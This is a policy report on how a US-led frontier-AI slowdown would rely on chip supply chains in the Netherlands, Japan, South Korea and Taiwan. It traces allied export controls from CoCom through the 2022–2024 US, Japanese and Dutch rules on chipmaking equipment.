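# How far a US-led AI slowdown depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

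## Slowing down from a lead, and the chip supply chain behind it

A slowdown from a lead is a policy proposal in which the country ahead in artificial intelligence deliberately slows its work on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and uses the time to work on safety while its rival is still behind. In the usual version, the United States slows down and China is the rival. The lead is the time China would need to reach current American capability, and it limits how long the slowdown can last. If China is twelve months behind, American companies can delay any given step by at most twelve months before China takes it first. If China speeds up and covers that ground in eight months, the maximum delay shrinks by a third. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use the label Plan B for a slowdown that the US government secures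 without a strong international agreement.

Plan B puts one government in charge. But China is behind partly because its companies cannot freely buy AI chips (processors built for training or running large AI models), the memory that sits beside them, or the machines that make both. Much of this supply comes from firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

### Why governments restrict compute

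An AI developer needs research ideas, data, skilled people and compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Ideas spread through papers and through people who change jobs, and anyone can copy data at almost no cost. Compute is harder to move unseen. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) names three properties that make it governable: outsiders can detect it, officials can count it, and few firms produce it. He estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor from 2023, and about five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants supply. He reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use goods on the control lists of the Nuclear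 Suppliers Group, a club of states that export nuclear technology.

A slowdown from a lead involves limiting AI training both at home and in a rival country. A government can limit it at home because it knows where the large data centres are, and abroad because the rival's chips come from a handful of factories.

Belfield's case depends on his stated assumption that AI progress will keep coming largely from more computing power. If developers found much more efficient algorithms, or learned to spread one training run over many small sites, a shortage of chips would hold a rival back less. His paper dates from September 2024, and supply has tightened since. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), argues that chip production has replaced electric power as the main limit on how fast AI companies can expand, and that supply is now limited because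 a few manufacturers invested cautiously in 2023 and 2024. A new factory takes two to four years to build.

Scarcity also means chipmakers lose less revenue when they withhold chips from one buyer, since another soon buys them. When regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the manufacturing slots to its next generation of chips, which American companies had already ordered. Makers of chipmaking equipment do not have other buyers waiting in the same way. China bought $49.3 billion of the $135.1 billion of chipmaking equipment sold worldwide in 2025, more than a third, compared with $31.5 billion for Taiwan (Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan, SEAJ, 2026).

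### One AI chip from design to data centre

Many companies help make Nvidia's Rubin, the processor that took over those slots. Nvidia designs the circuits in California but owns no chip factory. Its engineers use specialised software to lay out the transistors and check the layout for errors before the chip is made, and most of that software comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. Design is the most American step in the chain. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, a conservative think tank's advocacy paper with facts up to October 2025, attributes more than 75% of advanced chip design to three American companies.

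The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Rubin's foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the processor on silicon discs called wafers and cuts them into dies, the small rectangles that do the calculating. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The number refers to a generation of manufacturing and no longer to the size of any one feature. CNAS reports that this process has run near or above its planned capacity since late 2025, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance, and that customers have booked the newer 2-nanometre process through 2028.

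TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), citing the research firm TrendForce, gives it 72.5% of foundry revenue for April to June 2026, with Samsung at 5.9% and China's largest foundry, SMIC, at 5.4%. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis for the research firm IDC, forecast 44% for the year, because IDC also counts chips that firms make for their own products. For AI, a measure even narrower than TrendForce's is more useful, because TrendForce includes simple chips for cars and appliances, which many firms can make. CNAS puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at roughly 90%. TSMC also earns most of its wafer revenue from advanced processes. Those of 7 nanometres and finer brought in 79% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump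 after profit rises 68.7%*.

Some of this work is moving to the United States. TSMC's first factory in Arizona produces 4-nanometre chips, one generation behind what Rubin needs, and the company plans five more factories there as part of a $165 billion investment. According to CNAS, customers have booked all the capacity of the fourth Arizona factory, which is not yet under construction.

An AI processor needs fast memory to be of much use. Ordinary working memory (DRAM) sits some way off on the circuit board, so a processor relying on it to run a large AI model would sit idle while data travelled back and forth. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers to make as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. Three firms sell nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*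 (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American firm Micron at 18% (the shares total 101% because of rounding).

A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. The order may have changed again since. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM sales against $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred this from South Korean export statistics by region, so the estimate is rougher than company accounts would be. Which company leads matters little for export controls, because both are subject to the South Korean government. Their combined share rose from 79% to 83% over the year to June 2026.

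Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and the memory stacks. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), mounts them side by side on a common base with very dense wiring between them. Nearly every major AI chip uses it. In 2023, packaging limited output more than any other step. TSMC has greatly expanded its capacity since, but a CoWoS shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million. Server makers mount the packaged chips on boards with power supplies, networking and cooling, and ship them to a data centre.

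The foundry and the memory makers depend on the companies that supply their equipment. A chip factory builds chips on a wafer layer by layer. A deposition tool lays down a thin film, and a coater spreads a light-sensitive liquid, photoresist, on top. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist, a developer washes part of the photoresist away, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film underneath. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times for one chip.

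Lithography limits how fine a chip's pattern can be. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks it first among all equipment makers, with revenue of $27.5 billion. The previous generation, immersion DUV lithography, sends deep ultraviolet light through a film of water, and ASML shares that market with Nikon of Japan. A factory with only DUV machines can still reach 7 nanometres, and with more effort somewhat below, by exposing the same layer several times, but this lowers output and produces more defective chips. Both kinds of machine also need servicing after the sale, which includes repairs, parts and software updates.

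Tokyo Electron makes coaters, developers, and etching and deposition tools. Envalith, an investor-research site, puts its 2025 share of the coater and developer market at 91%. That figure is second-hand and may be inaccurate, but nobody disputes that the company leads. Japanese chemical companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, supply most of the advanced photoresist used in those coaters. Photoresist costs little compared with a lithography machine, but it spoils within months, so a factory cannot stockpile years of supply.

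### The four places and their nearest substitutes

| Place | Firm | Step | Latest share | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML | EUV lithography | Sole supplier, 2025; TechInsights | None on sale. Nikon (Japan) for immersion DUV. In China, SMEE develops lithography machines |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron | Coating and developing photoresist | 91%, 2025; Envalith | Screen (Japan). In China, Kingsemi |
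| South Korea | SK Hynix | HBM | 50% of revenue, second quarter of 2026; Counterpoint Research | Samsung, Micron (US). In China, CXMT |
| South Korea | Samsung | HBM | 33% of revenue, second quarter of 2026; Counterpoint Research | SK Hynix, Micron (US). In China, CXMT |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Chip manufacture | 72.5% of foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026; The Tribune | Samsung. In China, SMIC |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Advanced packaging | Nearly every major AI chip, 2026; CNAS | Intel and Amkor (both US). In China, JCET |

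Several of these steps are chokepoints because so few firms can perform them that their governments could cut a buyer off. The last column shows how far that depends on governments acting together. Outside China, the firm best placed to replace a supplier is usually in the same country, another of the four places or the United States. If Tokyo Electron alone stopped selling to China, China would lose some quality and some time. Likewise, if Micron stopped selling memory there, two Korean suppliers could sell more. Trade officials call it backfilling when a firm in one country sells what another country has forbidden its own firms to sell. American Compass complains that this is already happening, since American toolmakers face tighter rules on China than their Dutch and Japanese competitors, which still sell there in large volumes.

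The Chinese firms in the table are real competitors in ordinary chips but much weaker in the kinds that AI needs. CXMT, the country's main DRAM maker, had 9% of the world DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), but it does not appear in Counterpoint's ranking of HBM sellers for the previous quarter. Chinese foundries have built many new factories for older types of chip, but their share of the world market has fallen because most of the growth was in advanced chips and so went to TSMC. udn's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026) puts the combined share of the three largest at 8.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 9.7% in 2022.

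### Where American leverage comes from

The United States makes no EUV machines and only a minority of the world's HBM, but its government can still restrict what foreign firms sell to China because those firms depend on American suppliers. The clearest case is ASML, whose machines use light sources from Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013. A Japanese firm, Gigaphoton, makes a rival source for DUV machines, but no other company sells one that would suit ASML's EUV machines. Chip designers in every country rely on software from Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix use many tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three American firms among the world's five largest equipment makers. American Compass cites a 2023 US Commerce Department estimate that American, Japanese and Dutch firms together hold 90% of the equipment market, and an industry association's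 estimate that American firms alone hold almost half.

The United States has four legal tools for turning this dependence into control. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers all four.

A licence is official permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. If Lam Research wants to sell a controlled etching machine to a factory in Shanghai, it applies to BIS, which may approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse.

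The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, often even for goods that others can buy without one. If two Chinese factories order the same American vacuum pump and only one belongs to a listed company, the supplier can ship to the unlisted factory at once but needs a licence from BIS to ship to the other. Listing a company therefore falls short of an embargo. According to American Compass, a House committee found that BIS had approved a majority of applications to sell chipmaking equipment to listed firms.

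The minimum-content (*de minimis*) rule brings a foreign product under American control when controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, generally 25% for goods going to China. A part counts as controlled if it would need a licence to be shipped to China on its own. Under this rule, a $100 million Dutch machine going to China needs an American licence if it contains $30 million of such parts, but not if it contains $20 million. For some advanced equipment, the United States has lowered the threshold to zero, so a single controlled part is enough.

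The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) reaches further than the minimum-content rule because it depends on how a product was made, so it can apply to a product with no American parts. Suppose a Chinese company on the Entity List sends a chip design to a Taiwanese foundry that etches its chips with American machines. If BIS has applied the FDPR to that buyer, the foundry needs an American licence to deliver the chip. American Compass describes the rule as covering products that "incorporate" American technology, which blurs it with the minimum-content rule. A manufacturer can get below a content threshold by changing a few parts, but avoiding the FDPR may mean rebuilding the production line without American tools.

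A foreign firm that broke these rules would risk fines and, worse for a chipmaker, the loss of American spare parts and software. The threat is much less credible against a whole allied industry than against a single offender, because the United States depends on that industry too. If Washington stopped Cymer's light sources from reaching ASML, ASML could not deliver machines to TSMC, Intel or Micron, and American AI companies would soon run short of chips. Heavy use of these rules also gives foreign firms a reason to replace American parts wherever they can. American Compass wants Washington to act alone if necessary, but proposes first giving allies the chance to adopt their own controls, with help on critical minerals as an inducement.

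This leaves open whether the US could carry out the plan alone, as its supporters describe it, or would need the other four governments. American law might restrict sales from Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese factories enough to hold China back without those governments' consent, or it might work only while they cooperate. If their consent is necessary, it is also uncertain whether they would keep blocking sales to China throughout a slowdown that Washington had chosen.

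## Allied export controls from 1949 to 2021

The longest-running system of allied export controls was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China from 1949 to 1994. The Netherlands was a founding member, and Japan joined in 1953. South Korea and Taiwan never joined, although the United States later reached a separate agreement with South Korea. Membership peaked at seventeen countries.

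CoCom was based on a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty, and its members met in private in Paris. This informality suited governments that wanted to play down their trade discrimination against the Soviet bloc, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study by the Dartmouth political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025).

### Shared lists and a veto for every member

CoCom kept separate lists of arms, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1979), describes that list's three grades. Members embargoed the most sensitive goods, limited the quantity of others, and allowed sales of a third group if the seller's government monitored how the buyer used them.

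A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which took the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. Every member had to agree, so any government could block another's sale. The United States did nearly all the blocking. In 1977 CoCom refused 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. American firms had made 419 of the 1,087 requests, largely because they led the world in computers.

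The committee's refusals were not binding. A member could invoke its national interest and sell anyway, which a US official estimated had happened about twelve times in thirty years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee. When Britain wanted to sell Harrier jets to China, for example, it approached the other governments directly.

American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's $1.8 billion of trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The US Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but the United States never carried out the threat. The allies stayed for another four decades after this leverage faded, partly because membership was useful to them. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the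 shared list gave Japan a convenient reason to refuse requests from China or the Soviet Union for sensitive goods. Some West German officials thought Japan would be less careful without the list.

Members applied the controls more strictly when they felt more threatened. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 170 by August 1954. As relations with Moscow improved, the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union.

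Washington also used export controls in political quarrels, which irritated its partners. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision nine months later, but the contract eventually went to a French firm, an early case of backfilling.

The worst dispute concerned a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union, and in June 1982 he extended them to European companies supplying the pipeline with equipment based on American technology. European governments told their firms to honour their contracts anyway, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. The Soviet Union had lost almost nothing, and one of America's strongest tools against foreign firms had failed within five months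 because their governments protected them.

### Milling machines for a Leningrad shipyard

CoCom left each government to police its own companies, and its best-known failure happened in Japan. In October 1980 the KGB told a Japanese trading company in Moscow that it wanted a machine for making large ship propellers. The trading company brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. Toshiba had turned down Soviet approaches before, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment in breach of the rules.

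Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled milling machines, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied their control electronics. Toshiba Machine's licence application described a simpler model. A Leningrad shipyard used the equipment to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. How much the machines contributed is uncertain, since some Soviet submarines had become quieter before 1982.

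The sale became public in 1987, and Japan prosecuted two Toshiba Machine executives. The US Senate voted to ban all Toshiba imports. American companies that bought Toshiba components lobbied against the ban, and Congress passed a narrower penalty in August 1988. It barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years. It also barred the US government from buying from either company or its parent, with exceptions for defence needs.

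The penalty on Toshiba came four years after the last delivery, and American dependence on the company's parts had softened it. The case also shows how quickly one breach can lead to another, since Toshiba had complied with the controls while it believed its competitors were doing the same.

### How far CoCom held Soviet technology back

Few people have tried to quantify CoCom's effect, and their estimates differ. Lind and Mastanduno collect the main ones. Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated, from documents a KGB officer had leaked, that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates of the lead in the 1970s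 are hard to reconcile, and the department had an interest in both conclusions. In 1981 the economist Philip Hanson judged only that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military power because it delayed progress.

The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology despite CoCom, but used it badly. A deputy director of the CIA claimed in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had acquired about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Factory managers had little reason to adopt new technology, because they were rewarded for meeting production quotas. One group of chemical plant managers made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, in the American Foreign Service Association's journal,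 reports that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them idle, and 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on Soviet archives to describe a similar problem with smuggled computers, which rival Soviet organisations fought over.

AFSA's article argues that the best indirect evidence for the controls is how hard Moscow lobbied against them. The lobbying is good evidence that the controls were a burden, but it can't show how many years of delay they caused.

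The Soviet record may overstate what similar controls would achieve against China, because Chinese companies are much better at using foreign technology than Soviet ones were. China is also a far more important trading partner for the countries imposing the controls. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than 10% of CoCom countries' trade, while China is now the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. On the other hand, the Soviet Union could have looked to other countries for milling machines if Toshiba had refused to sell them, while only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines.

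### Wassenaar and the loss of the veto

CoCom closed in March 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia, and names no target country. Members agree on a common list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself whether to sell them and to whom. If the Netherlands refuses to sell a listed machine to China and Japan then approves an essentially identical sale, Japan only has to notify the other members.

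Under CoCom's unanimity rule, one cautious government could block another's sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement requires consensus only on what goes on its control list, so a single government can keep a new technology off it. Russia has used this rule to obstruct updates. EUV lithography machines were already on the list when the United States first tried to keep them out of China, but the listing only required the Dutch government to consider each sale, and the United States had no vote on its decision.

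### The EUV licence, 2018 to 2019

In 2018 SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML, and the Dutch government approved the export. An EUV machine fills about forty shipping containers and needs ASML's engineers to install it, so it is far harder to smuggle than chips.

American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. According to a Reuters investigation of January 2020, the US Commerce Department examined whether the machine had enough American parts to fall under the minimum-content rule, but it did not. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, therefore lobbied the Dutch government to block the sale. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had expired around the middle of that year, before ASML had shipped the machine, and the Dutch government did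 not renew it.

By letting the licence lapse, the government could refuse the export without announcing a ban or naming China. CoCom's secrecy had similarly spared its members from explaining their decisions at home. China's ambassador still warned in early 2020 that relations would suffer.

China was still cut off from EUV machines when Lind and Mastanduno published their study in September 2025, more than six years after the licence expired, and the Netherlands had changed prime ministers in between. But the Dutch refusal cost ASML little, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel wanted EUV machines as fast as ASML could build them. It also covered only EUV machines, so ASML went on selling immersion DUV machines to China, and SMIC bought more of them.

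### Huawei and TSMC, 2019 to 2020

Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, designed its own advanced chips, including Ascend AI chips, and paid TSMC to manufacture them. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. TSMC kept supplying Huawei because it made the chips in Taiwan and their American content fell below the 25% threshold.

On 15 May 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. TSMC used American equipment, so it now needed a licence to deliver chips that Huawei had designed. BIS gave foundries 120 days to finish chips already in production. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the announcement and told investors in July that it would ship nothing to the company after 14 September. In August BIS widened the rule to cover chips designed by other companies, because Huawei could otherwise have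 bought those instead.

Huawei had brought in about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. TSMC's revenue still grew in 2020, because other customers took up the capacity.

The change took four months and required no decision from Taiwan's government. Taiwan could have told TSMC to honour its contracts, as European governments told their firms to do in 1982, but it depends on the United States for its defence and so had strong reasons not to. TSMC was also seeking Washington's goodwill, and announced its first Arizona factory on the day BIS published the rule. An American rule on foreign firms therefore works best where the firm needs American tools and its government does not want to defend the sale. Both conditions were weaker in the pipeline dispute, when European firms could keep working without American approval and had their governments' support.

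The Dutch decision kept a type of machine from every buyer in China, while the American rule applied to only one buyer, so TSMC could still make advanced chips for other Chinese companies. In October 2024 it emerged that a chip TSMC had made for another customer was inside a Huawei AI processor. Huawei had got round the rule by having someone else place the order, and TSMC had obeyed it as far as it knew.

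The US government can lift or loosen its rules on foreign firms whenever it chooses. In 2018 the Trump administration barred ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, from buying American products because it had broken US sanctions on Iran and North Korea. President Trump lifted the ban after a personal request from China's leader, Xi Jinping. The United States kept its rule on Huawei but made exceptions for American companies. In late 2020 it licensed Qualcomm to sell Huawei chips for 4G phones while still blocking TSMC's deliveries. Allies had complained about similar American exceptions under CoCom.

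Neither modern case shows how long an ally would keep export controls in place at a serious cost, because ASML and TSMC both had other buyers waiting. Allies would have to give up more in a year-long slowdown if it extended to the equipment that China buys in bulk.

Huawei found another manufacturer, SMIC, which made the 7-nanometre chip in the Mate 60, a phone Huawei released in 2023. SMIC printed the chip on immersion DUV machines it had bought when ASML was still free to sell them.

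## October 2022 to December 2024: Japan and the Netherlands join the US controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The line appears at the start of *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) to the next two years of export controls. This goal broke with the older "n minus 2" practice of letting China buy technology about two generations old. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, argues in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the older idea became popular only after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no great rival.

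### The rule of 7 October 2022

Three weeks after the speech, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put Sullivan's aim into law. Earlier rules had mostly restricted named Chinese companies, but this one applied to the whole country. Exporters needed a licence to send anyone in China an AI chip above a set performance level, or a computer containing one. This covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training large models. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to these chips, so TSMC could not make them in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer without American permission. It extended the FDPR to a wider range of goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek and several national supercomputing centres.

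The rule required a licence to sell a short list of advanced chipmaking machines to any buyer in China. Almost any other American item, even a spare valve, needed a licence if the seller knew it was going to a factory there that made advanced chips. BIS counted logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres and below as advanced, along with DRAM of 18 nanometres and below and flash storage of 128 layers or more. It would normally refuse applications, but it promised to judge them case by case when the factory belonged to an American or allied company, such as Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC.

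BIS also began requiring "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) to get a licence to ship or service equipment that helped a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if the equipment contained nothing American. It based this requirement on a law on support for weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell which chips would end up in weapons. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, call this a novel judgement. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

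A US agency can put export controls into force on the day it releases them, before the public has commented. BIS did this with the tool controls. The restrictions on US persons followed on 12 October and most of the chip controls on 21 October. BIS accepted public comments until 12 December, after the whole rule had taken effect.

### Controls that foreign suppliers could undercut

BIS described the new controls as unilateral and promised to replace them if an international export control regime adopted the same ones. That was unlikely, because members of the Wassenaar Arrangement usually add items once a year, and Allen and Goldston estimate that an addition can take up to three years even when conditions are favourable.

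The rule left room for backfilling. Tokyo Electron could sell an advanced SMIC factory the etching machines that Lam Research could not, and ASML could keep selling the immersion machines that SMIC used for its most advanced chips. Neither Tokyo Electron nor ASML needed permission from BIS, which had left most Dutch and Japanese machines outside American jurisdiction.

One US official told Reuters soon after the rule came out that unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time" unless other countries joined. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* argued that the United States could reshape China's chip industry alone in the short term, but that the rule could have backfired disastrously over the medium to long term if Japan and the Netherlands had filled the gaps. China would have kept its supply, and American firms would have lost the revenue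 that pays for their research.

### An unpublished understanding

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November 2022 that her government would not simply copy the American measures. The Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, both visited the White House in January 2023. Officials from the three countries finished their talks in Washington on 27 January.

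The US, Japan and the Netherlands published nothing about what they had agreed, and some officials told CSIS that the result was better described as an "understanding" than a "deal". Japan and the Netherlands then each wrote a rule under their own law and avoided naming China, as the Netherlands had when it let ASML's EUV export licence lapse in 2019. China still saw itself as the target, and its ambassador to The Hague, Tan Jian, warned that Beijing "won't just swallow this". In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rule, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making some kinds of chip, would require a licence.

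Japan acted first. Its trade ministry announced on 31 March 2023 that it would require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the requirement took effect on 23 July. Eleven of the 23 were deposition tools, and the rest were for cleaning, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. Japan needed no new statute because a 1949 foreign trade law already gave the ministry this power.

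The Netherlands based its controls on an article of the EU's export control regulation that lets a member state control exports of unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The government published its rule at the end of June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and above, and some deposition tools made by another Dutch company, ASM International. ASML could still sell China older immersion models, including the NXT:1980i.

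Both governments required companies to apply for licences and kept the right to decide each case, rather than imposing a ban. The Dutch government gave ASML licences to ship the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023, so the controls did not yet stop deliveries. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partly withdrawn a licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had asked for the withdrawal a few weeks before the licence was due to end.

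The new rules were also narrower than the American ones. Allen and Goldston compared the laws of the main chip-producing allies and found that none had a real equivalent of the FDPR. Japan's list of restricted foreign buyers covered only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and EU countries had no such list. As of March 2025 no ally had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI or chip companies. Tokyo Electron could therefore sell an unlisted tool to an advanced Chinese factory, while Lam Research needed a licence to sell that factory anything.

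Allen and Goldston attribute this only partly to weak laws, since Japan and the Netherlands showed in 2023 that they could control goods outside the international lists. Willingness also mattered. The Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes both countries as dragged into the contest and still resisting controls on how buyers use equipment and on what their own citizens may do. Its wider case against the American controls is contentious, but its account of allied reluctance fits the record. Both governments adopted lists of goods, the form of control that required them to say the least about China.

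### How far the allies lagged

In October 2023 the United States tightened its rules again. Nvidia had responded to the first rule by designing the A800 and H800, chips for China with slower connections to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that they offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to both chips 375 days after the first rule, a delay for which no ally was responsible. By then Chinese companies had bought many H800s, and DeepSeek used them to train R1, the model whose release in January 2025 sent American technology shares down.

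A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), added more types of tool to the American list. It also covered ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the Dutch rule had not controlled. BIS cut the minimum-content threshold to zero for these machines when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. The zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country put the machines on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in September 2024, which moved the licensing decisions from Washington to The Hague. ASML called the Dutch move a technical change.

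The table counts the days from each American announcement to the date on which the allied rule took effect.

| US rule | Allied rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools, 7 October 2022 | Japan, 23 July 2023 | 289 days |
| Chipmaking tools, 7 October 2022 | Netherlands, 1 September 2023 | 329 days |
| Older immersion machines, 17 October 2023 | Netherlands, 7 September 2024 | 326 days |

During the first two delays, China could still buy machines that American officials wanted to keep from it. The third was less serious because the American rule already covered the advanced factories. If the Dutch date is instead taken as the day ASML's licence ended, the second delay was about 15 months.

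Most of the first delay came after the governments had agreed. They took 112 days to reach the understanding. Japan then took another 177 days to put its rule into force, and the Netherlands took 217. The Japanese and Dutch governments gave companies and trading partners the notice they expect of new rules, while BIS had given none.

If the United States began a slowdown with a twelve-month lead and only then asked its allies for new controls, a repeat of the Dutch timetable would use up almost eleven of those months. The slowdown would therefore have to rely mostly on controls already in force.

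### What China bought in the meantime

China's share of sales at ASML and Tokyo Electron rose steeply in 2023. ASML reports each country's share of its machine sales every quarter, and Tokyo Electron publishes a similar breakdown.

| Quarter | ASML: China's share | Tokyo Electron: China's share |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2023 | 24% | 39% |
| July–September 2023 | 46% | 43% |
| October–December 2023 | 39% | 47% |
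| January–March 2024 | 49% | 47% |
| April–June 2024 | 49% | 50% |
| July–September 2024 | 47% | 41% |

China's share of ASML's system sales was 8% in the first quarter of 2023, then rose sharply before falling back to 27% in the last quarter of 2024. ASML's annual sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024. Over the same two years, China's spending on chipmaking equipment from all suppliers grew from about $28 billion to nearly $50 billion, according to the industry association SEMI.

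Stockpiling before the rules tightened was one reason for China's high share of ASML's machine sales. ASML said that most of its Chinese deliveries in 2023 filled orders from 2022 or earlier, when it could not keep up with demand and had supplied less than half of what Chinese customers wanted. Other chipmakers then postponed their own purchases, which freed machines for China. Weak demand elsewhere also raised China's share, from 39% in the last quarter of 2023 to 49% in the next. ASML's machine sales to China fell from roughly €2.2 billion to €1.9 billion over the same period, but sales to everyone else fell faster.

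Most of the machines were also legal under every version of the rules. China was building many factories for older types of chip, and the controls were designed to allow sales to them. If the Dutch rule had come earlier, it would have stopped some of the most advanced immersion machines but not most of ASML's sales.

Older immersion machines can also help make advanced chips. *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, by the former US intelligence officer Christian Chung, calls this a loophole that China exploits at scale. Chung cites industry experts who believe the older models can produce Huawei's Ascend AI chips at 7 nanometres, and he wants to ban the sale to anyone in China of any immersion machine that can print below 20 nanometres. The existing rule depends on knowing what a buyer will do with a machine, and industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had set up shell companies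 to deceive American exporters about what they would do with their purchases.

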